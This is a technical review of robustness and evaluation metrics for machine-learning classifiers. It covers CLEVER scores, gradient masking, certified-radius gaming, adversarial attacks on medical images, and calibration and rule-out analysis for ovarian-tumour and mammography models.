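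Goodfellow's example is a staircase function, which rounds the input before it reaches the network. In the earlier classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the patient at (3, 2) is an L2 distance of 2.4 from a changed answer. If the software rounds each lab value up to the next hundredth, the true distance changes by less than 0.02. But the classifier's score is then flat between tiny jumps, so its slope is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER divides the margin of 12 by zero and returns the radius of the neighbourhood it sampled instead. With the radius of 5 that its inventors used, the patient's CLEVER score is 5, more than double the true distance.

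CLEVER's theory requires a limit on the slope, and a jump has none. Goodfellow meets this requirement by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, half a million random points have only about a 0.1% chance of landing on any of them. Computers also round every number, so in practice the theory's condition never strictly holds, and CLEVER gives no warning when this matters. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

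CLEVER's inventors, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they had designed the score for developers who can see inside their own network. Such a developer knows about the staircase and can get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced to break defences that hide their slopes. BPDA runs the input through the real network, staircase included, but calculates the slopes as if the staircase were a similar smooth function, such as a straight line. For the patient at (3, 2), this restores the slope of 5 and the score of 2.4.

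Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs and the DenseNet network. They added a step that masks the slopes by either cutting each colour from 8 bits to 3 or applying JPEG compression. With BPDA, the mean score against the runner-up category fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with the colour reduction and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking had not inflated it. All three means were below the mean attack distance of 0.206. But Weng and colleagues report only averages, and the later CIFAR-10 results show that averages can be in the right order while many individual scores are wrong.

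The reply addresses masking that the developer knows about, which Goodfellow had already conceded might be manageable, but not silent failures. The robust network in the CIFAR-10 experiment had no staircase or other deliberate masking, and more than half of its L-infinity scores were still wrong. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and points out that exposing it usually means designing a special attack for each suspect network. This is slow, and the right attack is often not obvious. CLEVER may still be useful as a rough comparison, but it is not reliable enough to use as a safety margin.

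### Public leaderboards in 2026

Gradient masking also affects robust accuracy. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for comparing networks on robust accuracy, runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack on every entry. It restricts defences that use randomness or solve an optimization problem for each input, because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust. It also invites outsiders to design attacks against particular networks, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

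An entry called MeanSparse shows why this second figure matters. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to a network that someone else has already trained.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, attacks using BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

MeanSparse appears to add about two points on both datasets under AutoAttack, but it makes both networks slightly worse under the stronger attacks. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset, which has 100 categories of small photographs.

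*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench lists. The last column of the table shows the average loss of accuracy on unchanged images, compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design where one was available.

| Dataset and size of change | Networks | Mean robust accuracy | Highest under AutoAttack | Accuracy lost on unchanged images |
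| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

MeanSparse networks rank first under AutoAttack on all four lists, and Bunzel describes them as the most robust. Under the stronger attacks, they are no longer the most robust on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists for L-infinity. AutoAttack may also slightly overstate their robustness on the other two lists.

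The newest network on these lists dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network that reaches 73.7% first on CIFAR-10. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting. Results published elsewhere are hard to compare with the lists. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which is almost as much as the 0.6-point gap between the top two entries on CIFAR-10.

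For more than a quarter of the test photographs, the best listed network for CIFAR-10 is either already wrong or can be made wrong by changing each colour value by at most 8 brightness steps. None of the four lists includes medical images.

### How average certified radius rewards the wrong models

A bad classifier can have a high average certified radius (ACR), even though the certificates being averaged are valid with the stated confidence. Sun, Mao and colleagues prove this in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, using a classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the most common class.

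If there are K categories, this classifier is right on at least 1/K of the images. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on how many of an image's N noisy copies get the winning answer, and here all of them do. The lower confidence limit for the true share, p_A, is then the value at which N agreements out of N would have a probability of only α, where α is the accepted risk of a false certificate. That value is α^(1/N), so

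ACR ≥ (σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, so the useless classifier can reach any ACR at all.

However, the growth is extremely slow. At α = 0.001, the usual 100,000 copies allow a maximum radius of 3.8σ, and doubling that radius would take roughly 500 trillion copies. The more practical problem is that the useless classifier can outscore a much better one at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, on data with two equally common categories and σ = 1. After the majority vote, this second classifier is right on every image, while the useless one is right on only half.

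| Noisy copies per image | ACR of the useless classifier | ACR of the classifier that is always right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The higher-scoring classifier changes twice, even though both classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier keeps the higher score. At 100,000 copies, the same formulas give it about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the other classifier.

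The cause is that Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. That adds as much to ACR as raising p_A from 0% to 76% on a hard image. Improvements on a hard image add nothing while p_A stays below 50%.

To see whether this bias alone could produce record scores, Sun and colleagues trained networks to neglect hard images. Partway through training, they discarded every image for which the network classified fewer than 40% or 50% of the noisy copies correctly, depending on σ. They also trained on easy images more often and searched for noise that would still cause errors on them. The table compares their mean ACR over three training runs on CIFAR-10 with the ACR of the best earlier method.

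| Noise (σ) | Training images discarded | Best earlier ACR | ACR when neglecting hard images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.562 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.815 | 0.843 |

Sun and colleagues claim the record at all three noise levels based on their main runs, but the repeated runs show a clear lead only at σ = 1.0 and practically a tie at the other two. On ImageNet the method fell just short of the record, with 85% to 97% of the gain that earlier methods had made over plain training with Gaussian noise. The method discards up to 42% of its training images and still matches years of research, which is strong evidence that ACR can be gamed.

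The method that neglects hard images is less accurate on unchanged images. At σ = 0.5, it classifies 59.3% of them correctly, compared with 68.7% for plain training with Gaussian noise, which has an ACR of only 0.562. Discarding images doesn't always reduce this accuracy. It rose by nearly three points when Sun and colleagues used that step alone at σ = 0.5, and the search for harmful noise seems to have caused most of the loss. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose from 9.4% to 29.0%, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

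They also reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised their network and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten relied on ACR for that claim, without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

As a replacement, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the certified accuracy at each radius, using the noise level that works best there, if everyone uses the same number of copies and the same α. If these settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test images, measured with many copies. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for their own settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of at least 81%, and 31.6% of the test images reach that with Sun and colleagues' training method.

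One network's distribution of p_A is better than another's only if more of its images reach every level from 50% up, and often neither network meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' own network has the highest ACR but is the worst of those compared at levels below 75%. Knowing this is more useful for choosing a network than knowing the ACR.

### Medical classifiers under attack

Attacks on medical classifiers go back to the late 2010s. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) credits Finlayson and colleagues with showing that small crafted changes to chest X-rays and skin photographs could flip the diagnosis. They did the same to a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, with changes that people couldn't see, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). Ma and colleagues later found medical images easier to attack than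 ordinary photographs. They suggested that this is because medical images contain fine detail and because the networks used, which were designed for everyday photographs, may be needlessly large for medical tasks. Most studies since then have mainly reported the attack success rate, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. This rate doesn't measure how much the attack had to change the images.

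A high AUC does not protect a classifier against attack, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ill patient scores 0.51 and every healthy one 0.49, the AUC is 1. An attacker who can shift each score by just over 0.01 can reverse the order and bring the AUC to 0.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured such a fall in AUC. The researchers attacked three network designs, each trained both to detect atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and to recognise a range of chest diseases. Three of their four attacks change pixels directly: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for small changes. The fourth uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the X-ray from a text prompt containing one artificial word. The attack adjusts that word's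 meaning until the classifier misclassifies the redrawn image.

| Task and network | Unchanged | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
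| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked classifier ranks patients worse than random guessing would. The diffusion attack cut the atelectasis ResNet's AUC by 0.19, while PGD cut it by about 0.01, so someone who tested the classifier only with PGD might have called it robust.

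The comparison between attacks is less clear than it appears in the table. PGD is a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method and should do at least as much damage within the same size limit, yet it does less in half of the rows. The fast gradient sign images were also visibly much more distorted, so the two attacks were probably not the same size. The diffusion attack has no limit under any norm, so these results can't be turned into adversarial distances.

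Without such a limit, the attack might have changed an image enough to show a different disease. A clinician therefore compared the original and altered images, and gave the same reading for 95.9% of them in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the task with many diseases. About a quarter of the altered images in the second task no longer looked like the same diagnosis, so some of the classifier's "errors" on them may have been correct. Pal and colleagues call this check preliminary and want more radiologists to repeat it. The networks were also mediocre before the attack, at 0.68 to 0.83.

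Defences helped only a little. Blurring the images or compressing them raised the AUC under the diffusion attack from 0.44 to about 0.46. Adversarial training raised it to 0.54, still far below the 0.80 on unchanged images.

Mouton and colleagues' ordinary networks scored practically zero under attack on all five medical datasets. The researchers also ran an experiment that helps explain how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. They changed each training image by at most 4/255 per pixel, just enough to make a trained network give a randomly chosen wrong answer, and then relabelled the image with that answer. To a specialist, the new dataset would look like the old one with the wrong labels. They trained a second network on this dataset alone, then tested it on the ordinary test set with the correct labels. It scored 59% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on pneumonia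 X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

The second network can only have learned this from the tiny alterations. Medical images therefore contain faint patterns that people can't recognise but that help predict the diagnosis. A network that uses them does better on clean test images, but an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the scan. Adversarial training discourages networks from using these patterns, which lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points.

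### From a successful attack to a harmed patient

One counterexample proves that a lower bound is unsound, and one useless classifier with a high ACR proves that the metric can be gamed. But successful attacks, however many, don't show how often patients will be harmed. That depends partly on how often someone tampers with the images, which none of these experiments measured. Pal and colleagues suggest that an attacker might break into a hospital's image-processing systems or alter scans in transit, but they report no actual case. The rate of harm also depends on who else looks at the scan. If the clinician's reading stays the same for 95.9% of the altered images, a radiologist who reads every X-ray independently would catch many of the classifier's errors, while a system that clears patients automatically would pass them on.

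Worst-case distances are a poor guide to robustness against accidental damage, because random noise rarely points towards the nearest boundary. The standard CIFAR-10 network's mean L2 distance, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, is less than one brightness step out of 255 per value. If the network behaved like a linear classifier, random noise would have to be about 55 times as large to have a similar effect. That would be about 37 brightness steps per value, which anyone would notice.

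*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* tests several common networks on medical images with realistic random damage, which is more relevant to accidents than the worst possible change. The researchers still choose the types and severity of the damage. A hospital would need to know how often its own scans are damaged in those ways to turn the results into an expected number of wrong diagnoses.

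## Clinical validation data scored in several ways

Researchers built ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, all of whom were due to have surgery. Of these women, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues scored ADNEX on the same women with all 32 measures in their review, so we can see how much the assessment of the model depends on the measure.

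### ADNEX ranks well but predicts too few cancers

The AUC is 0.911. By resampling the women 1,000 times, Van Calster and colleagues got a 95% interval of 0.894 to 0.927. Hanley and McNeil's standard error formula gives nearly the same interval without any resampling. With 434 positive cases and 460 negative ones, Q₁ is 0.8365, Q₂ is 0.8686 and A² is 0.8299, so

SE = √{[0.081 + 433 × 0.0066 + 459 × 0.0387] / (434 × 460)} = √(20.7 / 199,640) = 0.0102

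Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.891 to 0.931. Both intervals round to 0.89 to 0.93.

Most tests of ADNEX are less precise. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) found 47 validation studies with a median of 261 tumours. With the same AUC and the same share of cancers, 261 tumours would give an interval of 0.87 to 0.95.

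A high overall AUC can also mask low sensitivity to some tumours. *Preoperative Risk Stratification of Adnexal Masses* (2025) reports that several studies found ADNEX less sensitive to borderline and early-stage tumours, which often look like benign ones on ultrasound. The AUC here pools these tumours with advanced cancers, which are easier to recognise.

ADNEX did worse on calibration. The simplest check is to add up the predicted probabilities, which gives the expected number of cancers. For these women the total was about 353, but 434 had cancer, so the ratio of observed to expected cancers was 1.23.

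That ratio doesn't show which women got the wrong probabilities. Two other measures help, and both use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The calibration intercept is the amount to add to every woman's log-odds so that the predicted total matches the observed total. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25 and turns a predicted risk of 10% into 20%. A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with an interval that includes 1, so the spread was about right and the main problem was that the probabilities were too low.

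A calibration plot shows this most directly. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of cancers on the vertical axis, so a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, with an average gap of 9 percentage points. Even a perfect plot wouldn't prove that the model is right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

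### Net benefit, step by step

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX sorted the women as follows:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged for advanced surgery | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, all per person tested. The calculation has four steps:

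1. True positives per woman: 414/894 = 0.463.
2. False positives per woman: 164/894 = 0.183.
3. Odds of the threshold: 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.
4. Net benefit: 0.463 − 0.183/9 = 0.443.

The number means little until we compare it with what surgeons could do without a model. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to everybody catches all 434 cancers but also leads to 460 needlessly extensive operations, for a net benefit of 0.485 − 0.515/9 = 0.428.

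ADNEX is therefore better than operating on everyone, but only by 0.014. It spares 296 women with benign tumours the bigger operation and misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared women, which leaves 116. Using ADNEX is as good as sparing 116 of the 460 women with benign tumours and missing no cancers.

The advantage is uncertain because there were only 20 misses, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.025. Van Calster and colleagues advise against basing the decision on such intervals. They argue that under decision theory a surgeon should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

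The advantage is small partly because nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating on everyone was a reasonable policy. ADNEX also helps doctors outside specialist centres decide whom to refer, and their patients include many women who never need surgery. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, a study in 36 centres, tested ADNEX on this broader group. If 10% of patients had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, operating on everyone would have a net benefit of 0, compared with 0.060 for ADNEX.

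A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds. As the threshold rises from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians consider reasonable, the net benefit of operating on everyone falls from 0.458 to 0.142. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies throughout this range, so surgeons who disagree about the threshold can still agree that using the model is better than not using it.

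### Recalibration and the measures it makes worse

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX with a formula of the form

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

They chose a and b to fit the 894 women. Because b is positive, the women stay in the same order and AUC can't change. Other measures do:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed/expected cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 |
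| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1, at 10% | 0.597 | 0.399 |

The last three measures are improper, meaning that a wrong model can score better than the correct one. Scores on these measures got much worse even though the predicted probabilities got better.

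We can work out why from the published rates. Recalibration raised most of the probabilities, and 118 more women crossed the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. Of these, 13 had cancer and 105 didn't, so 13 more women were classified correctly and 105 fewer were, which lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. But a surgeon who accepts nine needless operations per cancer should accept this change, which adds about eight per cancer.

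Not every improper measure fell. Sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, as it must when a model flags more people and drops nobody.

Recalibration increased net benefit only slightly, though. The 13 extra cancers minus 105/9 comes to 1.3 cancers among 894 women. The women whose treatment it changed were close to the threshold, where the two operations are about equally good. The correction matters more to a woman who wants to know her risk, because the original model might have told her 10% when her actual risk was closer to 20%. The ratio of 1.00 was guaranteed, since Van Calster and colleagues tested the new formula on the same women they had fitted it to.

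The published version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), still recommends reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. For ADNEX, this last plot shows that most women with benign tumours had predictions close to zero, while those with cancer had predicted risks ranging from moderate to high.

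### Rule-in, rule-out and gray zones

With one threshold, the model classifies every patient. A hospital could instead set two thresholds, use the model's classification for scores at the extremes and have a doctor review every patient in between. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) calls the middle range a gray zone and shows how to draw ROC curves for tests that have one. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* describes a screening scheme of this kind, in which the software clears or recalls a woman only when its classification is certain, and two radiologists read the remaining mammograms.

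Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, set the two thresholds according to how reliable a hospital wants the answers to be. The hospital chooses a minimum NPV for clearing patients and a minimum PPV for flagging them. The procedure then tries every score in the validation data as a cutoff:

1. The rule-out zone is everything below the highest cutoff at which the cases underneath still meet the NPV target.
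2. The rule-in zone is everything from the lowest cutoff at which the cases above still meet the PPV target.
3. The gray zone is whatever is left, and a human must review it.

The targets apply to each zone as a whole, so the error rate near a zone's edge can be much higher than the target allows overall. Suppose the 290 lowest-scoring patients are all healthy and the next 15 all have cancer. The NPV for all 305 patients is 95.1%, so with a target of 95% the software would clear all 15 patients with cancer.

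Kim and colleagues also sum up the gray zone in one number, the gray zone area, which is the share of healthy patients the software doesn't clear multiplied by the share of ill patients it doesn't flag. In a simulation with 5,000 ill and 5,000 healthy patients, they created two models that both had an AUC of 0.960. With both targets at 100%, one had a gray zone area of 0.709 and the other 0.344. If the two shares were equal in each model, the first would leave 84% of patients to humans and the second 59%. The first model's scores had wide, overlapping distributions. A few ill patients with very low scores are enough to stop a model from clearing many healthy ones, but among 5,000 ill patients they barely change the AUC.

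The simulation shows that AUC doesn't determine how much work a model can safely take over. But the two areas depend on the number of patients as well as on the models. With a 100% target, each additional ill patient either lowers the rule-out cutoff or leaves it unchanged. The simulated scores came from beta distributions, which allow ill patients to score arbitrarily close to zero, so with enough patients both rule-out zones would shrink to almost nothing.

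The gray zone area can also be the same for two models that perform very differently in practice. A model that clears 90% of healthy patients and flags nobody has an area of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and so does a model that clears nobody and flags 90% of ill patients. In breast screening, where more than 99% of women are healthy, the first would decide almost 90% of cases and the second less than 1%.

### The mammography reversal

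Kim and colleagues tried the method on two unnamed commercial mammography products, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The test set was 1,000 screening mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, 400 with cancer and 600 without.

| | AI Solution #1 | AI Solution #2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.928 | 0.882 |
| Cleared at the 100% target | 167 | 290 |
| Share of the 600 healthy women cleared | 28% | 48% |

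The product with the lower AUC cleared 123 more women without missing a cancer (95% interval: 87 to 150). It cleared 163 women whom the other product left in the gray zone, and the other product cleared 40 whom it did not. At targets below 95%, the product with the higher AUC did better because its gray zone shrank faster as the target fell.

The choice depends on how the hospital plans to use the software. AUC weights all healthy-ill pairs equally, while the strictest rule-out depends only on how many healthy women score below the lowest-scoring cancer. A model can rank more pairs correctly than another and still be worse for rule-out because it gives one cancer a very low score.

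### How much zero misses can prove

This also makes the result fragile. At the 100% target, the rule-out cutoff is the score of a single woman, the lowest-scoring of the 400 with cancer. None of the 400 can score below it, so even a model that assigned scores at random would have no misses in its rule-out zone, although the zone would contain only one or two women on average.

Suppose a hospital had fixed the cutoff in advance and then found no cancers among 290 cleared women. If a share q of such women have cancer, the probability of finding none in 290 is (1 − q)^290. This probability falls to 5% when q is 1.03%, so the upper limit on the share of cleared women with cancer, at 95% confidence, is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cleared women gives approximately the same limit. For the other product's 167 cleared women, the limit is 1.8%.

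In fact, Kim and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same women. For a single model, the upper limit stays at about 1%, because it already allows for a long run of healthy women before the first cancer. But zero is no longer a sensible estimate of the miss rate. A new woman with cancer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the 400 earlier women with cancer, so she has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below them all. If the hospital also uses these data to choose the product that clears more women, this second choice could favour a lucky result. Allowing for it raises the limit to about 1.3%.

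The 1 in 401 figure applies to both products, because both cutoffs come from the same 400 cancers. On this evidence, the two would miss cancers equally often but differ in how much work they save, although Kim and colleagues call the higher-AUC product "operationally less safe".

Part of that difference could be luck. Suppose the scores of healthy and ill women followed two normal curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.928 and 400 cancers, the share of healthy women below the lowest-scoring cancer would fall between 4% and 39% in 95% of samples. That is a wide range for a figure meant to guide policy, and the first product's 28% is well inside it. With an AUC of 0.882, the range would be 2% to 25%. The second product's 48% is far above this, so that product probably gives fewer cancers very low scores than a typical model with its AUC. The reversal may well be real, but its size is much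 less certain than the published interval suggests.

That interval comes from the bootstrap, which creates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the 1,000 women. About 63% of these samples contain the lowest-scoring cancer and have the same cutoff as the original data. The others have a higher cutoff. None can have a lower one, because the bootstrap can't produce a cancer that scores lower than any in the data, though a hospital should worry about encountering such a cancer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds near 100% rest on very few cases, and that bootstrap intervals may not fully account for this.

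It would help to know how many women each product clears if it is allowed to miss one or two cancers. If the first product's total rose from 167 to 350 with one miss allowed, the reversal would depend on one woman's mammogram.

### From 40% prevalence to screening

Cancer was far more common in the test set than in screening. RSNA gives a prevalence of 8.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 examinations for the two groups in its scheme, and the Norwegian screening data had 8 per 1,000.

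The workload is easy to correct. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, give the share of patients that software rules out as

(1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)

where p is the prevalence. The second product has a specificity of 48% at its rule-out cutoff and missed no cancers, so at 40% prevalence it clears 0.6 × 0.48 = 29% of women. At 0.8% prevalence it would clear 48%, and the first product 28%. If the scores behave the same way in screening, the advantage is larger than it looks in the test set.

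The reliability targets are harder to carry over. One of Kim and colleagues' example policies for high-volume screening requires an NPV of at least 99%. At 0.8% prevalence, software that cleared every woman without analyzing any images would have an NPV of 99.2%. Low prevalence also makes the NPV of 99.8% to 99.9% that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports for another product less reassuring than it sounds. That product classed 58.2% of digital mammograms as low risk. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women, those figures would mean that 7% to 15% of all cancers were in the low-risk group.

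The PPV target has the opposite problem. At 0.8% prevalence, even a product that catches every cancer needs a false positive rate below about 1 in 2,350 to reach a PPV of 95%, and 600 healthy women are too few to verify a rate that low.

Kim and colleagues did examine prevalences from 1% to 40%, by keeping the 600 healthy women and drawing women with cancer from the original 400, with repeats allowed, until the sample had the right prevalence. This shows how the zones respond to a different mix of the same cases, but it doesn't settle whether the reversal would hold in screening. At 1% prevalence, each sample contains only about six women with cancer. The lowest score among six will usually be much higher than the lowest among 400, so the rule-out zone grows and the software seems to rule out more women safely. But a new cancer would have a 1 in 7 chance of scoring below all six. For a cutoff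 that misses none of six cancers, the 95% upper limit on the share of cancers missed is 39%.

The simulation also assumes that healthy women's scores and those of women with cancer each keep the same distribution as prevalence changes. Usher-Smith and colleagues' work on the spectrum effect gives reason to doubt this, because the mix of obvious and borderline cases often changes with prevalence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot replace real-world validation, and they call for large studies at several centres.

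*Triage with AI* (2025) applied Mirai, an open-source model, to a larger dataset of 114,229 screening mammograms. With a low cutoff, the model ruled out 36% of them, including 49 with cancer. With a higher cutoff, it ruled out 75%, including 223 with cancer. Mirai isn't either of Kim and colleagues' products, so its errors can't be attributed to those products. But with this many mammograms, the researchers could count the missed cancers at each cutoff and compare them with the work saved, which is more useful than knowing only the highest cutoff that happens to miss none.

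### What the radiologist would have done

A cancer in the rule-out zone harms the patient only if a radiologist would have found it. In *Triage with AI*, radiologists had found 30 of the 49 cancers below the lower cutoff, and 141 of the 223 below the higher one. Moving from the lower cutoff to the higher one would save about 44,500 more readings and miss 111 more cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 400 readings saved.

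Sensitivity and specificity alone aren't enough to determine whether a loss of sensitivity is worth a gain in specificity. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that the usual simulation of a rule-out device removes cases from radiologists' past readings and leaves their other decisions unchanged. Removing cases can't raise sensitivity or lower specificity, so the result is almost always ambiguous.

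Fan and colleagues resolve this with expected utility, which here ranks policies the same way as net benefit. They value finding a cancer 162 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, which is equivalent to a decision threshold of 0.6%. Earlier researchers had estimated this ratio from how American radiologists behave, assuming that experienced radiologists already make the best possible trade-off. That assumption is debatable, because radiologists who fear lawsuits may recall more women than is good for the patients.

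One dataset had 26,540 US mammograms with a cancer prevalence of 0.7%. When the software ruled out 19.3% of them, sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. That is about one more missed cancer and 185 fewer false alarms. If one missed cancer counts as much as 162 false alarms, these changes nearly offset each other. Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement at any threshold.

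They also used figures from an earlier Norwegian study with another 122,969 examinations, where two radiologists normally read every image:

| Examinations ruled out | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 26 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 21 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 12 | 5.3 |

Ruling out 70% of examinations avoids about 19 false alarms per 1,000 women and misses 0.8 cancers, or 24 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Fan and colleagues didn't apply the ratio of 162 here, because European radiologists recall fewer women than American ones. Using a separate estimate for Europe, they found that expected utility fell as the software ruled out more examinations. Their calculation doesn't count the time radiologists would save, which is usually the reason for considering such software.

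Mastrianni and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, explain why the software's ROC curve isn't enough to predict how the software and a radiologist will perform together. In a rule-out workflow, the clinic recalls a woman only if both flag her. Suppose each flags 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy women. If their judgments are independent, together they flag 64% of cancers and 1% of healthy women. If they always flag the same women, together they flag 80% and 10%. Ideally, then, software for a rule-out workflow flags the same cancers as the radiologist, so that it rules out few cancers the radiologist would have found, but different healthy women, so that few of them are recalled.

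They prove this for several broad families of score distributions. If each reader's own performance stays the same, the partial AUC of the combination rises as the readers agree more on women with cancer and falls as they agree more on healthy women. Both effects reverse in a rule-in workflow, where either reader alone can trigger a recall. So software that is excellent at clearing women may be poor at flagging them, even with the same AUC.

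The theory matched three mammography datasets well, and better than the common assumption that the two readers' errors are independent. In a Swedish dataset, the correlation between the software's scores and the radiologist's decisions was 0.67 for women with cancer and 0.07 for women without it. Letting the software clear about half of the healthy women raised specificity from about 89% to 94%, while sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of four breast-density groups. The software's AUC was 0.91 overall, but ranged from 0.95 for the least dense breasts to 0.86 for the densest.

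The software was weaker in an American dataset, with an AUC of 0.79, and its correlation with radiologists on cancers was only 0.40. When it cleared half of the healthy women, specificity rose from 77% to 88%, but sensitivity fell from 76% to 70%. The test set had 119 images with cancer, so the fall in sensitivity amounts to about eight images.

Kim and colleagues don't report this kind of agreement for their two products. They found that radiologists were least accurate on the women whom the software cleared, mostly because of false alarms. This is partly unavoidable at the 100% target, because no women in the cleared group have cancer and a false alarm is the only mistake a radiologist can make. The finding still suggests that ruling these women out would prevent many needless recalls, a benefit that the number of cleared cases doesn't measure.

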